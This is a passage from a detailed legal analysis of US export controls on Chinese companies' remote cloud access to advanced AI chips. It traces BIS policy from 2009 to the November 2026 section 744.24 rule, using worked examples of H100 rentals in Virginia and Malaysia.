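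The threshold was 10^26 operations, the initial figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. At $5 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $350 million. Chips were so scarce at the time that a customer who wanted more than 512 usually had to negotiate with the provider, so the provider would have noticed an order this large.

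Heim and Egan also explained how a provider could tell whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one for users. During training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data with one another in a regular pattern, but little data enters or leaves the cluster. A chatbot sends small amounts of data to many addresses, and its traffic falls at night. The provider can observe both patterns without reading the customer's files.

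This answers SIIA well on the size of a project, but not on what the finished model can do. CSET pointed out that "capabilities of concern" had no standard definition, and that a model's dangerous abilities may be discovered only after extensive testing, if at all. It thought a computing threshold was imperfect but probably the best way to find large models.

CSET warned that a developer might also stay below a threshold by splitting its work between data centers or providers. Heim and Egan suggested that providers share information about customers approaching the limit, using cryptographic methods that would reveal only the customers they had in common. They also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much computing power US providers were selling to each region, since a sudden rise in small Chinese contracts might indicate evasion.

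If the Shanghai company ran its 1,000 H100s for 60 days at the same efficiency, it would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations for about $7.2 million. That is 2 percent of the threshold, so the company would not need to evade anything. Its use would appear only in the regional figures, as a small part of China's total.

SIIA's point about encrypted workloads is a much weaker objection to rules about customers than to rules about models, because a provider can refuse to serve a company headquartered in China without knowing what the company is running. But CSET noted that Chinese customers might hide who or where they were, so any restriction would depend on how well providers checked. Heim and Egan proposed that providers find out who ultimately owned each large customer, to make shell companies less useful.

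BSA and SIIA both asked BIS to publish the names of any restricted customers. A list is easy to check, but a listed company can rent through a new, unlisted one. A headquarters test avoids that weakness but requires more investigation, and SIIA called determining a company's ownership "exceedingly complex."

BIS also raised a way to limit training without monitoring customers. In question 2, it asked about chips that could exchange data quickly only within a fixed group of, for example, up to 256. A customer could rent thousands of these chips but could not efficiently train a very large model on them. BIS offered to consider exempting such chips from its controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that features of this kind would put buyers off American chips by raising worries about privacy and US government monitoring. A fixed limit on connections does not monitor anyone,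 but wary buyers might not believe that.

### Whether a restriction was worth its costs

BSA, CSET, and Heim and Egan all advised BIS not to cut off China as a whole, while SIIA urged "great caution." Their reasons concerned the likely results more than the law.

CSET argued that the new headquarters rule had already dealt with the main threat, Chinese-headquartered cloud companies with data centers abroad. It expected Chinese customers to be more comfortable sending their data to such companies, and Chinese regulators to be more relaxed about it.

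But if a Chinese cloud company cannot buy H100s for use in Malaysia, its customers have a reason to rent from a Malaysian company that can. CSET acknowledged that American and other foreign providers could still serve these customers. It thought few Chinese companies were renting from such providers, but that more might if the gap widened between the chips available outside China and those available inside. The forecast was reasonable, but it did not justify leaving the matter alone for long. By 2026, the Associated Press was reporting on Megaspeed's business with Chinese companies.

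CSET's argument also depended on the headquarters rule being more settled than it was. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS had not defined "headquartered" and proposed a test based on the law under which a company is organized. That test would have been simpler for exporters, but it could have created a large loophole. Alibaba's parent company, for example, runs its business from Hangzhou but is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

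CSET also expected Chinese law to limit the problem. China's Data Security Law requires a security review before certain "important data" can leave the country, and CSET thought that companies handling sensitive military data would mostly be barred from using foreign providers. This is a good reason to doubt that the Chinese military would train its own models in US data centers. The law would be less of an obstacle to a commercial company that trained a model on public web pages, downloaded it, and later sold it to the military.

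Several commenters feared that customers would switch to foreign providers. CSET reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2023, so American companies would bear most of the cost of a rule that covered only Americans. Foreign rivals were already buying chips, including the Indian provider Yotta, which had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000. Yotta's suppliers needed no US license. A foreign provider could also avoid a US-person control by taking Americans off its China sales team.

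These objections are strong against a control on US persons but weaker against a control on chips. Yotta's H100s came from Nvidia, so BIS could have attached rental conditions to their delivery. SIIA asked that any restrictions apply equally to American and foreign providers. Without other governments' cooperation, controlling the chips was the most practical way to do that. Heim and Egan preferred cooperation, starting with places that had many data centers, such as the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and Japan.

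BSA and CSET also warned that banning remote access would speed up China's development of its own AI chips by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers. This could happen, because a company that can rent H100s has less need for an inferior domestic chip. The same objection could be made to the ban on selling chips to China, which BIS had adopted anyway.

One argument for restraint was that renting chips to Chinese companies through the cloud gives the United States information and leverage that it loses when those companies use their own. CSET suggested that reports from cloud providers could help officials measure China's progress in AI. Heim and Egan proposed starting with restrictions only on large-scale use by companies on the Entity List, since the government could quickly cut off other customers if a serious risk appeared.

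Cutting off access stops further training, but it does not recover a model that the customer has already downloaded. Heim and Egan answered that American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, and that Biden's order required them to report their safety tests to the government. Officials would therefore learn of a danger before Chinese customers could reproduce it. Their argument depended on the American lead lasting and on the order staying in force, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

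### The January 2024 proposal on foreign customers

SIIA had also called question 1 redundant because Biden's order already provided for reports on large training runs. Less than two weeks after SIIA commented, the department proposed rules to carry out that part of the order. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would also carry out President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers.

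Both orders relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers act, which lets the government regulate services directly. BIS therefore did not need to treat remote access as an export, and it proposed putting the rules in part 7 of the Commerce Department's regulations rather than in the EAR.

The proposal's two main requirements were that US IaaS providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report to the department when they knew that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model that might be used in cyberattacks.

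In the Virginia case, the provider would have collected the Shanghai company's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which it logged in. It would have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. After these checks, it could still have rented out the 1,000 H100s. It probably would not have had to report the training run. The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models required a report, and the company's run would have been far below the order's initial threshold.

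BIS took its broad definition of "knowledge" largely from the EAR. A provider that rented out 48,000 connected H100s could hardly have claimed not to know what they were for. SIIA's objection about encrypted workloads would have been stronger for smaller orders.

The Malaysian operator would have had no duties of its own, because it was not a US provider. BIS said that even an American provider's foreign subsidiary would not count as a US provider. But if the operator had resold computing power from an American provider, that provider would have had to require the operator to verify its foreign customers.

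BIS also proposed a power to prohibit cloud accounts or set conditions on them. The Secretary could have used it against particular foreign persons, or against customers in a country where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks. The wording might have been broad enough to cut off customers in China, but the Secretary would first have needed to investigate and make a finding about cyberattacks. That would have made it hard to justify using the power against a company training a shopping assistant.

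The department accepted comments until April 29, 2024, and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the proposed reporting requirement. The identity checks rested on Trump's 2021 order, which remained in force, but the rule was still a proposal, so American providers had no duty under it to identify the Shanghai company or refuse it service.

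### Cloud access under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule under ECRA a week before Biden's order was revoked. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to start complying with most of it. It included BIS's first limits on renting out advanced AI chips, which BIS imposed through its existing authority to regulate the delivery of chips and the export of model weights.

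The limit on chips applied in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. BIS created a license exception that let companies based there buy H100s without a license if they signed a certification. The buyer had to promise, among other things, not to give companies from outside the allied group IaaS access "sufficient to train" a model above the 10^26 threshold, unless BIS authorized it.

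The old login condition in License Exception APP used the same technique. A Japanese operator that broke its promise would have violated a condition of receiving the chips, but the customer's login would still not have been an export. The promise also would not have stopped the operator from renting 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company for a few months, far too little time to reach the threshold.

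The rule required a license for H100s going to Malaysia, which was outside the allied group, but BIS created another exception for small quantities. Any buyer without a parent in China or another D:5 country could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, if the supplier shipped directly to it. The operator's 1,000 chips, at 15.8 million, would have fitted within that limit. BIS described conditions on the quantity, the buyer's headquarters and the uses prohibited by part 744, but none requiring a promise about cloud customers. The operator could therefore have bought its chips under the AI Diffusion Rule and rented them all to Shanghai.

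Larger orders would have needed a license or approval under the validated end user program, and BIS could have used either to set terms for cloud access. For most countries outside the allied group, BIS capped the chips it would normally license through 2027 at a TPP of 790 million per country, or about 50,000 H100s. It said that the owner of the chips should apply to the validated end user program and that any separate company operating them also needed approval, but it did not require approval for customers who only logged in.

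The other limit was on the trained model. BIS added a "red flag," a warning sign that should prompt questions, for providers that helped a company from outside the allied group train a model above the threshold. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model's weights. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither risked aiding a violation. This partly fixed a problem BIS had left in 2009, when nobody seemed to be responsible for a download by a customer abroad.

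BIS also used a new foreign direct product rule to extend its jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. The rule treated the chips as major components of a plant and the weights as its product. A Shanghai company that trained a model above the threshold in Malaysia would have needed a license to bring the weights to China, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

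But in both Virginia and Malaysia, BIS was controlling the model file, not the use of the chips. A Chinese customer with access to 48,000 H100s in Virginia could have trained its model there, left it on the rented servers, and let its own users query it from China. BIS said it was imposing "no new restrictions" on access to models through applications or through programming interfaces, which connect models to other software.

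Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS wanted to keep the largest clusters and the most powerful model weights in places it trusted while letting people elsewhere benefit from them. Remote access made that possible, so although it was partly a way around the controls, it was also partly how BIS meant the rest of the world to use advanced AI.

### What survived the change of policy in May 2025

Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because on May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with countries outside the favored group. BIS left the text in the regulations until November 2026.

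On the same day, BIS published a policy statement about chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies. BIS warned that suppliers might need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered support by Americans and in-country transfers of chips that a provider already had.

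The reference to in-country transfers suggests that BIS thought a new use for installed chips could require a license even if nobody moved them. That supports half of the argument that renting out chips in Malaysia could be a transfer. But BIS was applying its existing restrictions on weapons and military intelligence, and a provider that knew only that its customer was Chinese did not meet the second condition. The Malaysian operator could keep renting chips to the Shanghai company for ordinary commercial training.

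## How the November 2026 rule reaches rented computing power through the chips

BIS's May 2025 policy statement, much like its November 2026 rule, controlled the delivery or use of the chips and not the rental itself. The statement's weakness was its military condition. A provider that checks its customers can usually find out that one of them is headquartered in Shanghai, but rarely what that customer plans to do with a model that does not exist yet.

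In January 2026 BIS instead used license conditions that required a buyer in China to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS could insist on this because the buyer could not lawfully get the chips without a license. The Malaysian operator, which took delivery of its H100s at about the same time, needed no license and so accepted no conditions. For most of 2026, BIS therefore had more formal control over remote access to a licensed cluster in Shanghai than to the one in Malaysia.

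The November rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if the person doing so has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to give certain companies access to what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls "a significant volume of computing power." The rule covers companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS replaced the military purpose in its 2025 statement with an amount of computing power, which a provider can see much more easily because it already meters each customer's use.

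### Which transactions need a license

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, related products that contain such chips, and the associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor, when it is shipped separately. The control applies to data centers "wherever located," and under section 744.24 it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the restrictions as covering data centers in countries under US arms embargoes.

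Suppose the Malaysian operator orders another 1,000 H100s in January 2027 and the seller knows they are for the Shanghai company. The seller needs a license under section 744.24, but it would need one anyway, because another part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS chose those five countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Section 744.24 makes more difference in a country such as Japan, where the destination alone does not require a license.

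American cloud companies can receive chips in the five countries without a license as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). But BIS attached that exemption to the five-country requirement, not to the control on remote access. An American provider could therefore send 1,000 H100s to its own building in Malaysia to serve local banks, but would need a license to send them there for the Shanghai company.

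BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. An application for the Shanghai company to buy the same chips for its own site in Malaysia would instead face a presumption of denial. So BIS still treats renting more leniently than owning, even in a rule meant to bring the two closer together. A reasonable argument for this difference is that a provider can cut off a tenant's access later, whereas a seller can't take back a chip.

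The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems," such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS exempted them because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. If the Shanghai company built a language model for online shoppers, the exemption probably wouldn't cover it, because someone could adapt the model to sort intercepted messages, which would be much harder with a system that only ranks products.

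This exception brings back a problem that cloud companies raised in 2024. An operator can count a customer's chips without looking at what they are running, but it would have to look to confirm that they are running a recommender system. A social media company with 5,000 rented H100s could use 1,000 of them for a language model, and the operator might see only that all 5,000 were busy.

### What the seller or operator has to know

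Whether a person breaks the rule depends on what they know when they make the export, reexport or transfer. A seller that ships chips to an operator with only Malaysian customers, and has no reason to expect others, does not break the rule if the operator signs a Chinese customer a year later. The operator is then responsible for the license requirement.

The EAR's usual broad definition of knowledge applies, and BIS also expects data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. In 2009, BIS told a cloud provider that it did not need to ask about a customer's nationality. An operator abroad that followed that advice now would risk missing the fact that determines whether a license is required.

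The control still applies if the Shanghai company rents through a Malaysian subsidiary, because the ultimate parent is in Shanghai. It also applies to rentals through a reseller, because it covers "direct or indirect access." If a broker in Singapore rents the 1,000 chips and passes them on to the Shanghai company, the operator needs a license if it knows about the arrangement. This is difficult to apply in practice because the operator may see only the broker's name and one bank account.

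Partial ownership is a harder case because the license requirement, as BIS describes it, depends on headquarters. A Singapore company in which a Chinese investor holds 30 percent does not have a Chinese parent in the usual sense. Yet BIS wants the due diligence to include "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the D:5 countries or Macau. The best way to reconcile these is to treat a minority stake as a reason to ask more questions that does not create a license requirement on its own. It is also unclear what "headquartered" means for a company that moves its head office from Shanghai to Singapore but leaves its engineers behind. In its comments on the 2023 rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked BIS to define the word.

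The rule also uses the phrase "to or for," and the word "for" may matter a good deal. If the Malaysian operator's own engineers trained a model on behalf of the Shanghai company and delivered only the finished file, the customer would never have logged in to a chip, but the operator would still have used its computing power "for" a company headquartered in China. The broader wording seems to cover this arrangement, which a test based on rental alone would miss.

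The same wording could cover more than BIS intended. A Chinese company might send questions to another firm's language model running on H100s in Malaysia. The company would not control the chips, but each answer would use computing power, and with enough users the company's share could pass the threshold. Whether this counts as indirect access is debatable. BIS's stated concern with "training or running" advanced models supports counting it. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, expressly placed no new restrictions on using models this way.

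### Counting to 12 million

BIS set the threshold for significant computing power at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. An H100's TPP is 15,832 before rounding.

- 757 chips × 15,832 = 11,984,824, which is below the threshold.
- 758 chips × 15,832 = 12,000,656, which is above it.

H100s usually come eight to a server, so in practice a rental reaches the threshold at 95 servers. The Shanghai company's 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15,832,000, almost a third above the threshold, so section 744.24 covers a new rental of that size in Malaysia. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers: fewer than 340 of Nvidia's B200s are enough, since each has a TPP of about 36,000.

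TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how much work they do, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, while one that rents 757 for four years is under it. In one year, 757 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it is still enough to train a large model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 757 H100s provides that many chip-hours in about five months.

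DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and developers now use far more computing power for their best models. The threshold therefore makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a leading model on one rented cluster, but the company could still train a useful one. BIS may have wanted this, since it said that it was preventing use "at a computing power level" suited to advanced models, and a lower threshold would have forced operators to investigate many small customers.

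BIS is less clear about whose use an operator has to count. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country and in others to "companies." Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same Malaysian data center. Each company's chips have a combined TPP of 7.9 million, for a total of 15.8 million. The operator needs a license if the threshold applies to everything the data center supplies to such companies, but not if it applies to each customer separately. The word "aggregate" favors counting the two companies together, and a cautious operator would do so.

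Shared cloud accounts raise another counting problem. An operator's Chinese customers might together use 300 H100s on an average day and 800 just before a product launch. The operator would have to cap their combined use or get a license if the busiest hour counts, but not if the average does. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and how the total is calculated. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

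### Linked data centers

BIS wrote the rule to add up computing power across "linked data centers," so that an operator could not stay under the threshold by putting 500 of the Shanghai company's chips in one building and 500 in another. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that a network joins into "a unified whole," so that they divide up the work and hold copies of the same data. The connection can consist of "digital links." Two buildings of the same cloud provider usually meet this definition, so the provider would have to count 1,000 chips.

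The computing power of two data centers that belong to unrelated companies usually isn't added together. The Shanghai company could rent 500 H100s from one operator in Malaysia and 500 from another in Thailand, and each would supply a TPP of only 7.9 million. CSET warned about a version of this splitting in 2024. Splitting slows the training of a single model, because the two sites must exchange large updates over a connection much slower than the cables inside a building. But a customer can train two different models, or train at one site and serve its users from the other, with hardly any slowdown.

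If the customer did connect the sites and split one training run between them, BIS could argue that the customer itself had linked the two data centers. That argument fits the phrase "digital links" fairly well, but it fits the idea of a unified whole less well because the operators would still share nothing with each other. Neither operator would have the necessary knowledge unless it had some reason to suspect that the customer was also renting from the other.

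The definition can also cover computing power spread across several linked sites. A provider might serve Chinese customers with 300 H100s in each of three linked buildings, for a combined TPP of about 14.2 million. A seller that knows all this needs a license to send chips to any of the buildings for that use, even if none looks important on its own. Morrison Foerster suggests that such operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

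### When an operator changes its customers

Chips last for years and an operator can change its customers quickly, so a control that covered only the original delivery would have been easy to get around. Section 744.24 requires a license if a data center abroad begins supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries after it receives the chips. The requirement applies to the data center's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that it applies even if the person who now has the chips had no part in the original sale.

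If the Malaysian operator had used its 1,000 H100s for local banks until December 2026 and then decided to rent them all to the Shanghai company, it would have needed a license first. The chips would not have moved or changed owners, but the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in end use, and supplying computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company is now a distinct end use.

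The rule settles much of the earlier dispute over tenants without deciding whether a tenant is an end user. Advocates of the tenant argument had to show that the Shanghai company became the chips' "end user," although it never received them. BIS no longer has to show this because it relies on how the chips are used, and the operator can remain the end user throughout. The operator's best argument about end use, that it sold computing power before and still does, also fails because section 744.24 describes the use more narrowly. The change of use takes place in Malaysia, where the chips are, so even the narrow reading of ECRA allows the rule to apply when the customer is in China.

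Cases near the threshold can be difficult. If the Shanghai company rents 700 H100s and adds 100 a few months later, its total TPP rises from about 11.1 million to 12.7 million. The added chips clearly go to a controlled use. The first 700 do the same work as before, but they are now part of a service above the threshold. The operator would be wise to apply for a license for all 800.

Before this rule, BIS's main example of limiting who could log in to a computer was the old condition in License Exception APP, which bound only those who had used the exception. Section 744.24 applies even to an operator that bought its chips without a license, agreed to no conditions and has never dealt with the US government.

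### Chips inside foreign-made products

Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR ordinarily exempt a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up no more than a set share of its value, often 25 percent. The rule keeps the United States from claiming control over, for example, a German machine because of one American sensor.

Section 744.24 removes the exemption only for the controls in that section. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because the control still applies to a covered US-origin chip after someone has built it into a foreign-made product or mixed it with other goods. The exemption does not apply if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

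This changes little for an ordinary AI server, since the chips usually account for most of the price, but it could matter for larger systems. Suppose a company in Korea sells a prefabricated data center, including the building, generators and cooling, for $100 million, of which $20 million is for US-origin chips. At 20 percent, the US content might have been low enough for the exemption. Under section 744.24, the seller still needs a license if it knows that the chips will supply the Shanghai company above the threshold.

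The H100s in the Malaysian example are subject to the EAR even without this provision, because of the foreign direct product rule.

### Why the Virginia rental remains outside the rule

A license requirement can apply only if there is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. The phrase "wherever located" describes the data center where someone will use the chips, and although read alone it would include one in Virginia, it does not remove that condition. The Virginia provider makes none of the three when it rents out its chips, because the chips stay where they are. The rental therefore appears to remain outside section 744.24, even though it is above the threshold and the provider knows who the customer is.

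BIS's own descriptions point the same way. The rule's summary refers to restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers "to overseas data centers," and the preamble refers to computing power in "foreign data centers." In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the problem as remote computing arrangements "involving data centers in third countries." ("Super intelligence" is the term this administration uses for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

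Chips in Virginia might still count toward the threshold for chips elsewhere. Suppose an American provider runs linked data centers in Virginia and Malaysia and gives the Shanghai company 500 H100s in each, for a total TPP of 15.8 million. The provider needs no license for the Virginia half. But if linked data centers can include American ones, the Malaysian data center belongs to a group above the threshold, and the provider needs a license to ship chips there from the United States for this customer. Nothing in the definition, as Morrison Foerster describes it, excludes American data centers.

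The contrast between Virginia and Malaysia also shows that BIS has restricted one use of the chips, wherever they are under US export jurisdiction, and has not declared the supply of computing power to be an export. The Shanghai company gets the same service from both places, but only one rental can require a license. The same would be true of two buildings in Malaysia if one of them used chips made without any US technology, because those chips would not be subject to the EAR.

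In 2024, commenters feared that a control on US persons would send Chinese customers from American providers to foreign ones. The November rule creates the opposite risk, because a Chinese company that cannot get a license for its Malaysian rental has a reason to look for chips in the United States. It would still face Treasury Department sanctions and the limits on American support for weapons work and military intelligence, but neither ordinarily stops a commercial training run. An American provider might turn the company away anyway, since the government has made its wishes fairly clear.

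### Operators that already had Chinese customers

The Malaysian operator in the original example was already renting its chips to the Shanghai company when BIS published the rule on November 19, 2026, so its position differs from that of an operator that takes on a Chinese customer after the rule. BIS wrote that operators like this one "must obtain a license" within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions."

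"Must" is the language of a legal duty, and Morrison Foerster locates the sentence in the regulation itself, at section 744.24(b)(3), as well as in the preamble. It therefore has more force than a remark in the preamble alone would. But the stated consequence is strange, because breaking an ordinary license requirement is a violation for which BIS can impose a fine, while here BIS threatens to restrict what the operator can receive later.

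This is probably because a license under the EAR authorizes a transaction, and it is hard to identify one here. The operator's chips arrived months earlier and have not been exported or reexported since. Its customer and the customer's use of the chips were the same on November 20 as on November 18, and without a change there is no in-country transfer. ECRA also defines a transfer as a change, so BIS could not easily solve the problem by rewriting its own definition.

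BIS could reply that renewing the rental contract is a new transfer, or that an operator which replaces the customer's old chips with new ones has changed the use of the new chips. Both arguments depend on the operator doing something after the rule took effect, so neither works well against an operator that lets a four-year lease run.

The provision is therefore best understood as a warning that BIS can back with serious consequences. The operator needs a license for any new advanced chips it wants to bring into Malaysia, and BIS can refuse. BIS could also put the operator on the Entity List, which would cut it off from many other American goods. For a company that depends on having recent chips, that threat may be worse than a fine. It is much weaker against an operator that plans to run its H100s until they are worthless and then close.

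BIS aimed some of its threats at governments, writing that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Threatening Malaysia's government makes sense if BIS doubts it can do much directly to a Malaysian company.

Even an operator that wants to comply could miss the deadline, because it has to obtain the license within 90 days, not just apply for it. The EAR give the government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application or refer it to the president, and some delays do not count toward that limit. An operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the 90 days ran out, and would then have to choose between cutting off a customer and ignoring BIS's warning.

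### Whether the earlier rentals were lawful

The 90-day provision would matter less if the earlier rentals had been illegal. Another part of the EAR, General Prohibition Ten, forbids people to use, store or service an item when they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. If the Malaysian operator had first rented to the Shanghai company without a required license, it could be committing a new violation each day it kept the chips running, and BIS would not need a new transfer to establish a violation.

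This is why the assertions about earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, matter in practice. A case against those deployments could begin with BIS's account of the existing law. BIS wrote that a license was already required to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If chips that a Malaysian company buys to serve a Shanghai customer are "for" that customer, the 2023 headquarters rule covered them.

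This argument is strong for some deployments, especially where the operator was a buyer in name only. Renting out chips that the operator knew would serve military intelligence was also legally risky before November 2026, as BIS had warned in its 2025 statement. But where an operator bought chips for its own business and rented them to any paying customer, the argument conflicts with much of what BIS itself had written.

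- In 2009 BIS told a cloud provider that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, and in 2014 it applied similar reasoning to a foreign server whose restricted users never received the software.
- In October 2023, in the same rule that introduced the headquarters requirement, BIS told a commenter worried about rented supercomputing that it was still considering how to respond.
- In May 2025 BIS warned cloud providers about training models for Chinese companies, but only where the models would serve weapons or military intelligence.

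The second of these is the most damaging. If the headquarters rule had already required a license for chips that served Chinese customers remotely, BIS could have told the commenter so.

The November rule itself also suggests that earlier law did not prohibit providing remote access. BIS described the control as "new" and gave existing operators 90 days to get a license if they wished "to continue providing these services." If BIS had thought the services were already illegal, it would more likely have told operators to stop and report themselves. The law firm Wiley Rein read the earlier law the same way in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

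An operator accused of a past violation could also argue that the Constitution generally bars the government from punishing someone under a rule whose meaning it has not fairly disclosed. ECRA leaves courts free to hear constitutional arguments. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fine because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given fair warning of how it read its own regulation. BIS's published opinions would make this argument unusually strong for an American company. A Malaysian operator with no property or presence in the United States might not be able to make it, because American courts have held that such companies lack the protection of the Constitution.

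BIS may not have to prove its legal position to change how operators behave. An operator that fears an investigation into its old rentals has a strong reason to apply for a license, cut off its Chinese customers, or at least stop taking new ones. Its bank and chip supplier may press it to do so even if its lawyers think BIS is wrong.

### What is left of the 2009 opinion

Wiley Rein says the rule does not "entirely upend" BIS's earlier position but "materially narrows" what it protects. That seems right about the rule's effects, but BIS has hardly changed the legal reasoning of its 2009 opinion. It concluded then that a provider ships nothing to a customer who uses its computers over a network, and section 744.24 is consistent with that. The new license requirement depends on how the chips got to the data center and what the data center does with them.

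The opinion is still the main reason the Virginia provider needs no license to rent out its chips. It also still protects a Malaysian operator that rents 100 H100s to a Chinese university, because the computing power is far below the threshold. Above the threshold, the Malaysian operator's service is still not an export, but that no longer protects the operator, because putting the chips to that use is a transfer.

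The rule weakens the opinion's answer about nationality the most, because a large data center abroad now has to find out where its customers are headquartered.

The rule's origins may explain why it fits awkwardly with earlier statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's press release attributed both the text of the rule and the decision to issue it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Treasury specializes in sanctions, which can forbid a service outright and often give companies a fixed period to wind down existing business. The rule's 90-day provision closely resembles such a period. It would have been routine under sanctions law, but applying it under the EAR requires first identifying a transfer.
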